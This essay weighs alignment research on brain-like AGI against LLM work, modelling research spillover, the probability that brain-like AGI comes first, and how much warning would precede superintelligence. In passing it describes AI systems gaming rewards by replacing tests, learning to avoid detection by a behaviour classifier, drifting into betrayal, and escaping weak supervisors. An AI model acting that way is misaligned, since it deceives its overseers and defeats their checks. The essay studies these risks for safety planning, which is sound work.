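Byrnes's case for a small overlap starts from how an LLM learns. *Foom & Doom 2* explains that during the first stage of training, observing that the next letter is "a" directly makes the model tend to output "a" in that context. Nothing like this can happen in a brain, because predicting what someone else will do and commanding one's own muscles involve different signals, with no simple translation between them. People do copy each other, but only when they want to.

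Byrnes divides the human habits that LLMs learn from internet text into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, including incoherence and bad temper. The text contains much more of the first kind than the second. Training on human ratings then removes most of the third kind, but it can't change the ratio of the first two, because raters can't tell them apart. The next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, selects for success by any available means, and Byrnes expects this to shift the ratio towards betrayal. A brain-like AGI wouldn't start out with human habits, so there would be no favourable ratio to preserve.

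An LLM researcher might answer that developers could train a brain-like AGI with a reward they already use for LLMs, the scores from a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes replies that this works on LLMs because the model is already competent and the reward only has to make it more helpful. Developers also often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If they optimise much harder for the classifier's scores, the model finds strange outputs that the classifier wrongly rates as good, and it ends up printing the same word over and over. This failure is harmless because the model becomes less capable as it goes wrong.

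In a brain-like AGI, reward has to build all competent behaviour from scratch, so it must exert strong pressure. If that reward comes from a classifier that scores behaviour, Byrnes expects a good planner to learn to avoid being caught, since the scores can't distinguish that from behaving well. He thinks a workable reward function would look more like readable code. He estimates that the human genome builds compassion and the wish to follow norms into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines. If he is right, researchers are missing something small and specific, and could do a great deal of work on neighbouring problems without finding it.

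He also sees a difference in when the learning happens. Developers do most of an LLM's training before releasing it, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep changing its own connections as it worked things out. Its motives could start out good and change later, after it had thought of options its designers never considered.

This would also make it hard to use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, a strategy that many LLM researchers rely on. Suppose a system has spent six months planning a company. A supervisor that hasn't done the same learning can't judge one of its decisions in isolation, so checking a thousandth of the decisions is hardly easier than redoing the project. If the supervisor does learn everything the stronger system has learned, that may change its own motives. Byrnes also doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy enough to serve as the first supervisor.

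### The case for a larger overlap

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagrees. He accepts that a system like MuZero and an LLM can differ a lot in how hard they are to align. But he expects many or most of the techniques he thinks about to transfer, including training on human feedback, interpretability and control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI can do). He also expects that if a MuZero-like approach does arrive, it will have LLMs as components.

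A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* develops this second point, arguing that engineers could add LLM-style imitation to a brain-like design even though brains don't imitate that way. An early version would probably perform better with a lot of it, and developers would want results sooner. Such a system would start with human habits, so the methods for selecting among those habits could be applied to it.

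I find this the most serious objection to premise 2, because it needs no claim that Byrnes is wrong about brains.

It requires only that developers prefer a hybrid. Byrnes could reply that imitation would add little, since he thinks it brings a system up to existing human knowledge and not far beyond. But that reply addresses only capability, and a hybrid could get most of its later competence from reward while still getting some of its character from human text. It is unknown how much of that character would remain after years of further learning.

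LLM research may also move closer to brain-like AGI research as LLM training relies more on reinforcement learning. Byrnes says that if LLMs become AGI in his sense, it will probably be because developers have removed everything that keeps today's models from being badly misaligned and have made them learn continuously. If he is right, the two fields would overlap most in the scenarios where LLM research matters most.

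Herd's position lies between these two. He spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled the brain with neural networks. He gives a 50 to 90% chance that the first AI able to take control will be an LLM with added human-like abilities: lasting memory, the ability to notice its own errors, and better management of plans. He expects developers to align it mostly with today's methods, but those methods could produce a different result because a system that remembers and reflects may reinterpret the goals it started with. On this view, much LLM research carries over, but researchers have neglected how continual learning changes a model that was well behaved when its training ended.

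### Which kinds of work carry over

Work on the behaviour of trained LLMs probably carries over least to brain-like AGI, because it assumes a model that has already absorbed human behaviour. Most alignment researchers work in this area, which includes training on human ratings, giving a model a consistent character, and writing the instructions it follows.

Interpretability research is more likely to carry over. The designers of a brain-like AGI would badly want to read its model of the world and its estimate of how good each plan is. Techniques for finding a concept such as deception inside a network might need adapting but wouldn't depend on imitation. They could become part of the solution, since Byrnes wants a reward function that responds to what the system is thinking as well as to what it does. But a system that keeps learning also keeps changing its internal concepts, so a map of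 them would go out of date.

Tests and containment carry over in part. Byrnes lists procedures for testing AI in a sealed environment among the things people should prepare before the new paradigm looks relevant. Tests of what a system can do are less reliable if it can fail one today and work out the answer next week. Control methods also tend to assume a period in which people use somewhat dangerous systems and learn from the experience. Byrnes expects that period to last two years at most, and thinks it may not happen at all.

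Research on reward should carry over best. When a coding model gets a high score by replacing the tests it was supposed to pass, it exploits its reward function, as a brain-like AGI might. The groups that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists under reinforcement learning safety have 29 FTEs, several times the number working on brain-like AGI. Some of their work is about LLMs, though. Arb Research names David Krueger, who leads the largest of these groups, among the people who steer language models by editing their internal states.

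Neuroscience done for other reasons can help alignment research. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. Byrnes could not do his work without the neuroscience literature, which he puts at 100,000 papers. But the papers he most needs are about the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially the circuits behind social instincts. Tsao's research on how the brain recognises faces and objects mainly concerns the cortex, the part that learns. Findings about the cortex may help safety researchers know what kind of system to expect, but they are at least as useful to people trying to build it. A large neuroscience budget can therefore add very little to the effective workforce on alignment.

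### How spillover changes the calculation

Spillover is the share of work on one paradigm that also helps with another. Nobody has measured it for LLMs and brain-like AGI. The following numbers are invented, but they show how an average of about 5% could come about:

| Kind of work | People | Share that carries over | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping the habits of LLMs | 600 | 1% | 6 |
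| Interpretability | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Testing, monitoring and control | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Reward and reinforcement learning | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 5% | 51 |

If exactly 5% of LLM research carries over, the 1,000 people working on LLMs do as much for brain-like AGI as 50 dedicated researchers. Adding the 5 who already work on it gives an effective workforce of 55. Under logarithmic returns and with a 5% chance that brain-like AGI comes first, one more dedicated researcher is worth 0.05 × 1/55, or about 0.0009, down from 0.01 in the worked example. One more LLM researcher is still worth 0.00095, plus a little for the help with brain-like AGI, or about 0.001 in total, so the dedicated researcher no longer has a tenfold advantage.

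The general rule is simple. Let *n* people work on brain-like AGI and *N* on LLMs, and let a share *c* of LLM work carry over. A dedicated recruit is worth *p*/(*n* + *cN*). An LLM recruit is worth (1 − *p*)/*N*, plus *c* times the value of the dedicated recruit. The two are equal when the odds of brain-like AGI coming first are

(*n*/*N* + *c*) / (1 − *c*)

When *n* is much smaller than *N*, this is close to *c*/(1 − *c*), so the break-even probability is roughly the spillover share. For someone who thinks a tenth of LLM work carries over, the break-even point is about a 10% chance of brain-like AGI.

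| Spillover | Effective workforce | Advantage when *p* = 5% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10.5 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 15 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 55 | 0.9 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 105 | 0.5 | 10.4% |
| 20% | 205 | 0.2 | 20.4% |

Under this rule it hardly matters whether Byrnes has no colleagues or four, because at 5% spillover the indirect help is already ten times the dedicated effort. A flatter curve weakens the case for working on brain-like AGI. On ln(1 + *n*/50), which produced a tie without spillover, 5% spillover favours LLMs by about two to one. Spillover in the other direction changes little. If 5% of a brain-like AGI researcher's output also helps with LLMs, it adds only about 0.00005, because 1,000 others already work on them.

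80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and instead accounts for indirect effort by lowering its estimate of solvability. Either method works, but using an effective workforce of 55 and also lowering the solvability estimate would count the indirect effort twice.

The calculation treats spillover equivalent to 50 researchers as if 50 people had joined Byrnes and divided themselves sensibly among his questions, but LLM researchers choose their questions based on LLMs. Suppose half the value lies in reading and testing a brain-like AGI and half in designing its reward function, with logarithmic returns in each half. If all of the spillover goes to the first half and the 5 dedicated people work on the second, one more person on the reward function is worth 0.05 × ½ × 1/5 = 0.005. This is about five times the value of one more LLM researcher, with average spillover still at 5%.

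This version is also sensitive to small numbers of researchers. If the 10 equivalent researchers in the last row of the invented breakdown all help with the reward function, the effective workforce on that problem rises from 5 to 15 and the advantage falls below two to one. So the few dozen people who study how AI systems exploit their rewards matter more to this comparison than the hundreds who work on how chatbots behave.

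Someone who uses Herd's broad definition, which counts an LLM with memory and continual learning as brain-like, might raise *p* from 5% to 50%. But much more LLM research would apply to such a system, and if half of it did, the break-even probability would also be 50%. Combining the probability from Herd's definition with the spillover from Byrnes's narrow one would make the case for switching look too strong.

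## How likely it is that brain-like AGI comes first

If 5% of LLM research carries over to brain-like AGI, one more researcher does equal good in either field when brain-like AGI has about a 5.5% chance of coming first. So it matters whether the real chance is nearer 1% or nearer 20%. Nobody can calculate it, but several people have estimated it. They are often answering different questions, which explains part of their disagreement.

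### Four probabilities

A person who doubts that LLMs lead to AGI could mean any of these:

- LLMs will never reach AGI, however long developers improve them.
- Some other kind of AI will reach it before LLMs do.
- That other kind will be brain-like.
- It will arrive within a given period, such as ten years.

LLMs might be capable of reaching AGI in 2060, but another approach could get there first if somebody finds a better design in 2045. Byrnes allows for this in a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, where he says that readers can replace his claim that LLMs will stall with the weaker claim that they will slow down enough for another approach to reach AGI first. It is also possible that LLMs never reach AGI and that other approaches take a century.

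The *p* in the formula for marginal value is the chance that something other than an LLM comes first, multiplied by the chance that it is brain-like. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that LLMs fall short over the next 20 years. If LLMs do fall short, they think there is a 50% chance that another design succeeds in that time, and a 60% chance that such a design would be brain-like. Their *p* for those 20 years is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9%, even though they might say there is a 30% chance Byrnes is right.

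Byrnes puts the probability that sufficiently brain-like AGI will eventually arrive at well above 50%. Since he also expects LLMs never to reach AGI, the probability that brain-like AGI arrives first is nearly the same for him. Someone who expects LLM-based AGI in 2029 might be almost certain that somebody will eventually build brain-like AGI, but give it hardly any chance of being the first AGI that matters.

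On timing, Byrnes tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years", a range he gave in mid-2025 and repeated a year later, each time adding that it could be shorter or longer. He answers people who find 5 years too short by pointing out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. His only reply to those who find 25 years too long is that nobody can rule out its taking that long.

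### Why Byrnes expects LLMs to fall short

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have published dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations that support some of them have no practical use. If a theory were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks, does science and runs companies. Byrnes concludes that at least one learning algorithm is sufficient for AGI and that nobody has found it yet. He also thinks it must be fairly simple, because humans have only about 25,000 genes to specify the whole body, including the brain, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees.

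This is good evidence that an undiscovered algorithm exists, but little evidence about whether LLMs could reach AGI by another route. Some readers also doubt that the cortex is so different from current AI. One of them cited Beren Millidge, who has worked on both brains and machine learning and thinks AI models already use many of the cortex's methods. The same reader noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, perform about as well as it does, which might mean that scale matters more than design. Another reader answered that the alternatives could share a limitation because they all belong to the same overall approach.

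A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suggested that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing and that LLMs lack an equivalent of the brain's other parts. If so, AGI would be an LLM with some additions. Byrnes would be right that LLMs are missing something essential, but LLM researchers would be much better prepared for AGI than he expects.

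Byrnes also argues that imitation can take an AI only to about the level of existing human knowledge. He gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to copy and created a new one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says an LLM that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it.

One reader replied by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which artificial agents in a shared environment developed signals with interpretable meanings. But those agents learned by pursuing goals together and had no text to imitate, so the experiment fits Byrnes's view that a different kind of learning is needed. A better objection is that developers now train LLMs with rewards as well as by imitation. They can use proof-checking software, markets and physical experiments to score answers that no human has written. If this kind of training can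 keep adding new abilities, the limits of imitation don't limit LLMs.

Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company without human help is meant to capture what is missing. A reader objected that most people couldn't pass it either and depend on managers to keep them on track. Byrnes would reply that groups of people do pass it, with no outside intelligence assigning them tasks. A more practical weakness is that the test takes years. A system that was good enough in 2027 might not have the revenue to prove it until the 2030s, so the result will come too late to guide anyone's choice of research.

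Byrnes has never published his full case that LLMs will always fall short and doesn't plan to, so readers can't check his strongest reasons. In a comment on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he also called his forecasting record "basically nonexistent". He has thought about the question for years, so his confidence should count for something, but for less than an argument that other people have examined.

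### Would a better paradigm have shown signs already?

AI research attracts so much money and talent that one might expect somebody to have found a far more powerful paradigm already, if it were possible. Byrnes concedes that a very profitable technology seldom arrives suddenly when people could have invented it many years before. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these are weak comparisons, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases or baseball bats. The nuclear chain reaction is a better comparison, because it depended on advances in nuclear physics, and brain-like AGI may similarly depend on an advance in our understanding of learning.

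Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who expects most alignment techniques to transfer, thinks a stronger form of this objection is that people will have a worse version of the new paradigm before they have a complete one. The worse version may need far more computing power and may work best in combination with LLMs. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

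The history of technology gives some support to both views, because new designs often come from outside the dominant line of research but usually start out poor and improve gradually. In a related forum debate, one participant pointed out that nobody invented the car by tinkering with horses, and predicted that AGI would likewise come from a line of research now out of favour. Another replied that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. This second participant estimated that transformers changed the rate of progress in language modelling by less than a factor of two, and that a single innovation would need to change it by something like a factor of eight to lead to an AI takeover within a year. The nearest example to a jump within AI is machine translation, where neural networks quickly overtook elaborate hand-designed systems from 2014 onwards.

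Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would be unusually hard to spot. An LLM becomes useful early because it can learn human abilities from text. A system that learns mainly from reward has to build its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go without human games, and nobody will pay it much attention until it does something that LLMs can't. Until then it might look like probabilistic programming, a niche branch of AI with a few successes and some enthusiastic supporters. If he is right, the lack of commercial results is only weak evidence against brain-like AGI arriving in the next twenty years. It does make arrival in the next two or three years less likely, because some early version should be working somewhere by now.

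### From "plateau" to chess engines

In 2023, Byrnes called himself an "LLM plateau-ist". The post that introduced the term distinguished two reasons for this view. Some people believed on theoretical grounds that LLMs were the wrong sort of system. Others extrapolated from the models of the day and expected data or computing power to run out before LLMs reached AGI. Three years of rapid improvement are much stronger evidence against the second reason than the first.

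In a correction added in June 2026, Byrnes keeps the theoretical view but drops the word, and compares LLMs to chess engines. A chess engine, he writes, would level off at 50% on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, no matter how good it got at chess. LLMs might have a similar gap, in which case we could learn nothing about it from their scores on the things they are good at.

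In a discussion of the correction, a reader objected that nobody expects plain text prediction to reach AGI, and that the obvious route is to train an LLM with reinforcement learning in many different environments. Byrnes answered that people already use "LLM" to include this training, and that he still expects such systems to fall short. He added that they might conceivably take over the world without becoming a proper superintelligence, although he would bet against it.

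This matters for premise 1, which is about the first AGI *that matters*. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes a sceptic who takes the possibility further. The sceptic denies that LLMs are anywhere on a scale leading to general intelligence, but accepts that they could become transformative if they learn to handle tasks longer than a month. LLMs might even automate AI research and produce a system able to wipe out humanity, which the sceptic would still refuse to call AGI. Someone who thinks this likely should give brain-like AGI a low *p*, even if they agree with everything Byrnes says about the limits of LLMs.

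### The evidence from 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on its tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

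At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, around September 2027. The sceptic thought LLMs might become transformative at that length. A firm with 1,000 employees does about 10 million hours of work in five years, and if the same trend applied to a project of that size, LLMs would reach it around mid-2032. Byrnes's range for the next paradigm is 2030 to 2050. So if time horizons measure what they seem to measure, brain-like AGI would have to arrive near the early end of his range to come first.

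The trend is hard to extend to running a whole company, though, because that is very different from doing a long software task. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate, its success also falls quickly beyond its horizon, so a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 100-hour task only about 8% of the time. One commenter argued that people don't fail in this way, because they learn during a project. A step they couldn't do in the first week becomes routine by the fourth, so their chance of success levels off or even rises with more time. On this view, longer horizons are evidence that models make fewer mistakes, but not that they can learn on the job as people do.

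A more dramatic example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In 2025, Byrnes used it to show that an important discovery can go unmade despite large rewards, since nobody had proved it even though it carried a $1 million prize. He imagined the objection that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI, and answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily." In the same discussion, a reader who works with mathematics reported that OpenAI's o3 model gave a faulty proof more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything difficult. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis about seventeen months later, in November 2026.

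The proof doesn't refute Byrnes's point. The hypothesis dates from 1859, so its proof is still an example of a discovery that eluded people for a long time. But the proof is evidence against a low limit on what current methods can achieve, because no human had a proof for the system to imitate.

Sceptics can reply that a model can prove a theorem without having a new idea. Ruthenis makes this argument in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* about an earlier AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He calls that result large but "conceptually stale". If LLMs were getting generally better at having new insights, one would expect some small ones before a result of that size. He suspects that LLMs improve at original work only as fast as companies can hire scientists and train models on their judgement. A steady flow of new concepts from models without such training would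 refute this. So the Riemann proof is strong evidence against his view only if the proof needed a new concept, and much weaker evidence if it combined known techniques at great length.

The two views predicted different things:

| Observation | If LLMs lead smoothly to AGI | If LLMs will always lack something essential |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizons on checkable tasks | Expected | Surprising for a "plateau", expected for a chess engine |
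| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Expected sooner or later | Possible with known techniques, surprising with new concepts |
| Progress on tasks that are hard to score | Expected | Slow, and limited by human examples |
| An AI founding and running a large company alone | Expected within some years | Never |

The longer horizons barely help us choose between the smooth view and the corrected sceptical one. But the correction came after much of the progress it accommodates, so it deserves less credit than a prediction made in advance. The third row is more informative, and METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Suppose someone started the year at even odds between the two views and thinks the year's results were twice as likely if LLMs lead smoothly to AGI. Their probability that LLMs will always lack something essential should fall from 50% to 33%. That is a real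 change, but it leaves a substantial chance that AGI will require another paradigm.

In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast debate with Greenblatt, the host says he thinks data from human experts underlies most current progress and expects it to be a bottleneck. If he is right, LLMs could improve more slowly in areas where experts are scarce or can't explain what they do.

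If LLMs haven't fully automated AI research by about 2030 to 2032, one commenter on Byrnes's essay would take that as strong evidence that a new paradigm is necessary. The commenter argues that growth in computing power must slow by then, because chipmakers will need to build new factories, and that easily available text will have run out.

### How soon could another paradigm arrive?

Even if LLMs fall short of AGI, researchers still have to find another paradigm that can reach it. A reader of Byrnes's essay argued that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone expects AGI soon. Neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, so the reader saw no compelling reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years if LLMs fail.

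Greenblatt replied with an argument based on the price of computation. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> basic arithmetic operations in a lifetime. In 2025, that much computation cost around $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. If researchers can find AGI once they can afford many experiments of that size, they are now entering the period when they could find it. He didn't think reasons of this sort alone should raise anyone's probability of AGI in the next ten years above about 25%. He later gave his own estimate as around 20% if LLM progress fizzles.

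The reader asked why the benchmark should be the computation in one lifetime rather than the far greater amount that evolution used to produce the brain. Greenblatt gave evolution less weight because it is so inefficient. The reader replied that evolution also had far more data to learn from. They disagree partly about whether a newborn brain contains knowledge that a learning machine would have to acquire. Byrnes agrees with Greenblatt on this point, because he thinks the cortex starts almost empty.

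Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI forecasts, used a simpler method in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *t* years will probably last about *t* more. If the present is a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs, and *t* years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within *x* years is

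*x* / (*t* + *x*)

This is 50% when *x* = *t*, and 25% when *x* = *t*/3. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so there is a 25% chance of an equally large shift within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago, which gives a 25% chance of a shift of that size within about five years. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm have no reason to think it is far off.

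The answer depends heavily on how large a shift AGI needs. The table applies the formula to four milestones from Alexander's list:

| A shift as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 83% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptrons (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 14% |

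Alexander expects AGI to use deep learning, so he stops at the third row. Byrnes might belong in the fourth. In his 2023 footnote, he wrote that the most likely possibility was a kind of AI that doesn't use deep neural networks at all, and that he suspected he was the only full-time researcher on AI catastrophe who thought so.

A larger problem is that a shift as big as the transformer might not produce AGI. The transformer itself hasn't, at least by Byrnes's definition. If a third of such shifts would produce AGI, and half of those would be brain-like, Alexander's 25% becomes about 4%. His formula also uses only the time since the last breakthrough, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, but people know a good deal about who is working on AI and how it is going.

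Alexander uses some of that knowledge to argue that the true wait is probably shorter. There are far more AI researchers than before, and AI is starting to help them. The five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and companies have already built the computing power that a new design would need. But he also says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing anything else as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. They would then search seriously for another paradigm only after LLMs stall, which makes it less likely that one wins while LLMs are still improving. This concerns Byrnes less because he expects the breakthrough to come from people experimenting with toy models, who don't need a leading company's approval.

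### What researchers and investors expect

Surveys of AI researchers show much more doubt about LLMs than Byrnes finds among people in AI safety. For a report published in 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, in contrast with Byrnes's 95% guess for the safety field. But the survey came before the results of 2026, and "scaling up current approaches" might not include the new kinds of training that produced them. The association also didn't ask what would succeed instead.

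In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If AGI takes until the 2040s, another paradigm will have a lot of time to appear, but the date alone isn't evidence of which kind of AI will come first.

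Forecasters closer to the leading companies expect faster progress. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could largely automate AI research within four years and a 50% chance within eight. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader quotes a 25% chance by 2027 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Neither forecast uses Byrnes's definition of AGI, and the systems in both could transform the world before anyone runs his test.

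Investors have also started to fund alternatives to LLMs. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a long-standing critic of LLMs, left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Each company raised about $1 billion in 2026. Together with the more than $1 billion that Astera has committed to Dileep George's programme, that makes around $3 billion for designs whose abilities don't come mainly from imitating text. LLM companies spend far more, and investors can profit from a good robotics product without any AGI. Still, the money makes a new paradigm more likely to arrive soon, and it weakens the argument that nobody will look for one until LLMs stall.

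### Whether the alternative would be brain-like

One reader of Byrnes's essay complained that he writes as if there were a single next paradigm. The reader said that a wide range of designs is possible, some safer than others, and that brain-like AI is only one of them. A system could fall outside both the LLM family and Byrnes's category.

Byrnes answers in the 2023 footnote that the class of AGI he worries about is wide. An AGI based on model-based reinforcement learning might use deep neural networks or something quite different, and could even be a relative of LLMs. He thinks that which of these it is doesn't matter much for safety.

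The new companies suggest that this class is a natural place to look. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a machine that predicts the results of its actions with a learned model of the world. One part proposes actions, and another estimates how bad their results would be, partly from built-in drives and partly from experience. This is very close to Byrnes's description of the brain, although LeCun expects to be able to make such machines safe by design. In 2025, Silver and Richard Sutton argued for agents that learn mainly from their own experience and from rewards in their environment. Byrnes replied within weeks in an essay that their plan had an unsolved alignment problem.

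So if the first AGI isn't an LLM, it seems fair to give at least an even chance that it will be brain-like in this wide sense. It is less likely to share finer details with the brain, such as the circuits behind human social instincts, and research on those details is also less likely to apply to it directly.

### Putting the numbers together

Greenblatt has given two estimates that lead to very different values of *p*. In mid-2025, he thought that if AGI arrived before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that LLMs would be the key paradigm. If brain-like AGI accounts for half of the remaining 35%, *p* is about 17%, provided that AGI arrives before 2035.

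His other estimate was a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if LLM progress fizzles. If the chance of a fizzle is 30%, and we again count half of the alternatives as brain-like, *p* for the decade is only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3%. The first estimate is higher partly because it assumes that AGI arrives and partly because it includes designs that overtake LLMs while LLMs are still improving. Some of those designs would probably grow out of LLMs, so more of today's alignment research would apply to them, and the break-even probability would be higher too.

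A break-even point of 5.5% lies between these two results. Anyone whose estimate is near it should also allow for the possibility that Byrnes is right for reasons he hasn't published. Suppose his view implies a *p* of 60%, while the rest of the evidence implies 3%. Someone who gives his view a 20% chance should use 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 3%, or about 14%. Someone who gives it 5% should use about 6%, which is close to the break-even point. The 2026 results are a good reason to trust his view less than before, but the comparison favours LLMs only if a reader's confidence in his view falls below about 5%.

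## Whether the work can wait, or be left to AI

A 10% chance that brain-like AGI comes first is a reason for somebody to prepare for it, but not necessarily to start now. Alignment researchers could stay with LLMs and switch when the new paradigm shows results, or they could leave the preparation to AI systems, which already do some alignment research. Premise 5 is that neither plan would get the work done in time.

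### How much warning there would be

Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow very soon after the new paradigm first does something that people recognise as a step towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. He guesses that developers would need 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from that step to superintelligence, whereas AI 2027, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, estimates millions. Byrnes expects this work to take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run getting all the way to superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

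Byrnes also expects the system to need little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AGI at human speed, and that training it from scratch would take less than a thousandth of the computation that went into the LLMs of 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that. A leading developer who wanted to slow down and test each step would have to keep the algorithm secret and be far ahead of everyone else. He thinks even a developer who managed both would gain only months.

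The claim rests mainly on his belief that the learning algorithm is fairly simple, so developers would have few pieces left to find once a system works at all. He also points out that AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it. Developers of a brain-like AGI could then give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies and merge what the copies learn.

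Byrnes challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would make progress slow. The system would have to lack some ingredient that it doesn't need to do impressive things but does need to reach superintelligence, and developers would have to miss that ingredient through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of an ingredient like that. If developers do get stuck, he expects them to find the missing trick in the neuroscience literature. His argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself, which would make progress even faster.

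Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency. He says the core of an LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took years of research to get from there to today's models. The first brain-like system to match top experts might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes quotes three estimates of how fast LLM algorithms become more efficient, ranging from a doubling every eight months to a fourfold gain each year. At those rates, a thousandfold gain would take five to seven years. Byrnes replies that, to the extent that improvement is slow, it is slow because LLMs rely on data and computing power, and that this wouldn't affect brain-like AGI. He may be right, but nobody has a brain-like algorithm whose progress they could measure.

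A slow gain in efficiency would not necessarily give alignment researchers more warning, though, because a company with an LLM data centre could immediately supply the extra computation that an inefficient superintelligence needs. The slow gain would mostly create a period in which only a few companies could run such a system. That would help governments a great deal, but it would help alignment researchers only if those companies chose to wait.

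The two also disagree about what game-playing programs show. Greenblatt estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman, and chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes replies that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs and brain-like AGI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that on this comparison LLMs would first automate a good share of human work, and the new paradigm, using vast computing resources, would then take a year or two to overtake the best humans. Byrnes predicts a much more sudden change.

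Another commenter argued that evolution can only build on changes that are useful by themselves. So if the brain depends on, say, 20 separate innovations, developers who had found half of them would already have a weak or very expensive AGI and would still have to work to find the rest. A third participant replied that inventors developed the steam engine gradually too, but that a modern one copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in.

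Byrnes replies that a half-finished brain-like system wouldn't impress anyone, because it would have to do something LLMs can't. His claim is easier to defend than it first appears, because as LLMs improve, a rival must be more capable before people notice it, and is therefore closer to superintelligence when they do. Progress in 2026 made brain-like AGI less likely to come first, but it also reduced how much warning to expect if it does.

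The bar would be lower if developers could combine an early version with an LLM, as Greenblatt expects. Byrnes doubts that such a hybrid would work. He imagines fitting a person with a module that makes them repeat whatever they have heard someone else say in the same situation. They would no longer ask what something puzzling means, and they would probably learn more slowly. Greenblatt doesn't think LLMs use human data so crudely, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other kinds of tasks. If he is right, people would see a hybrid pass through intermediate levels of usefulness.

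Alexander also expects a smooth change. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that, in the past, a new paradigm took over when the old one stopped turning more computing power into better results, and progress then continued from about the same place. If LLMs stalled, he would expect a few months of confusion and then a similar rate of improvement. But he is describing paradigms that large laboratories adopt to keep scaling. It is less clear that the pattern would hold for a paradigm that doesn't need them.

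Brain-like AGI may not fit on a gaming card. One reader estimated that a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each needs one byte of memory, an AGI of that size would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times what such a card holds. The comparison between connections and stored numbers is very rough, and Byrnes thinks the brain's computation is less demanding than such counts suggest. If he is wrong about the hardware, he could still be right about the two years, but there would be far fewer groups to watch.

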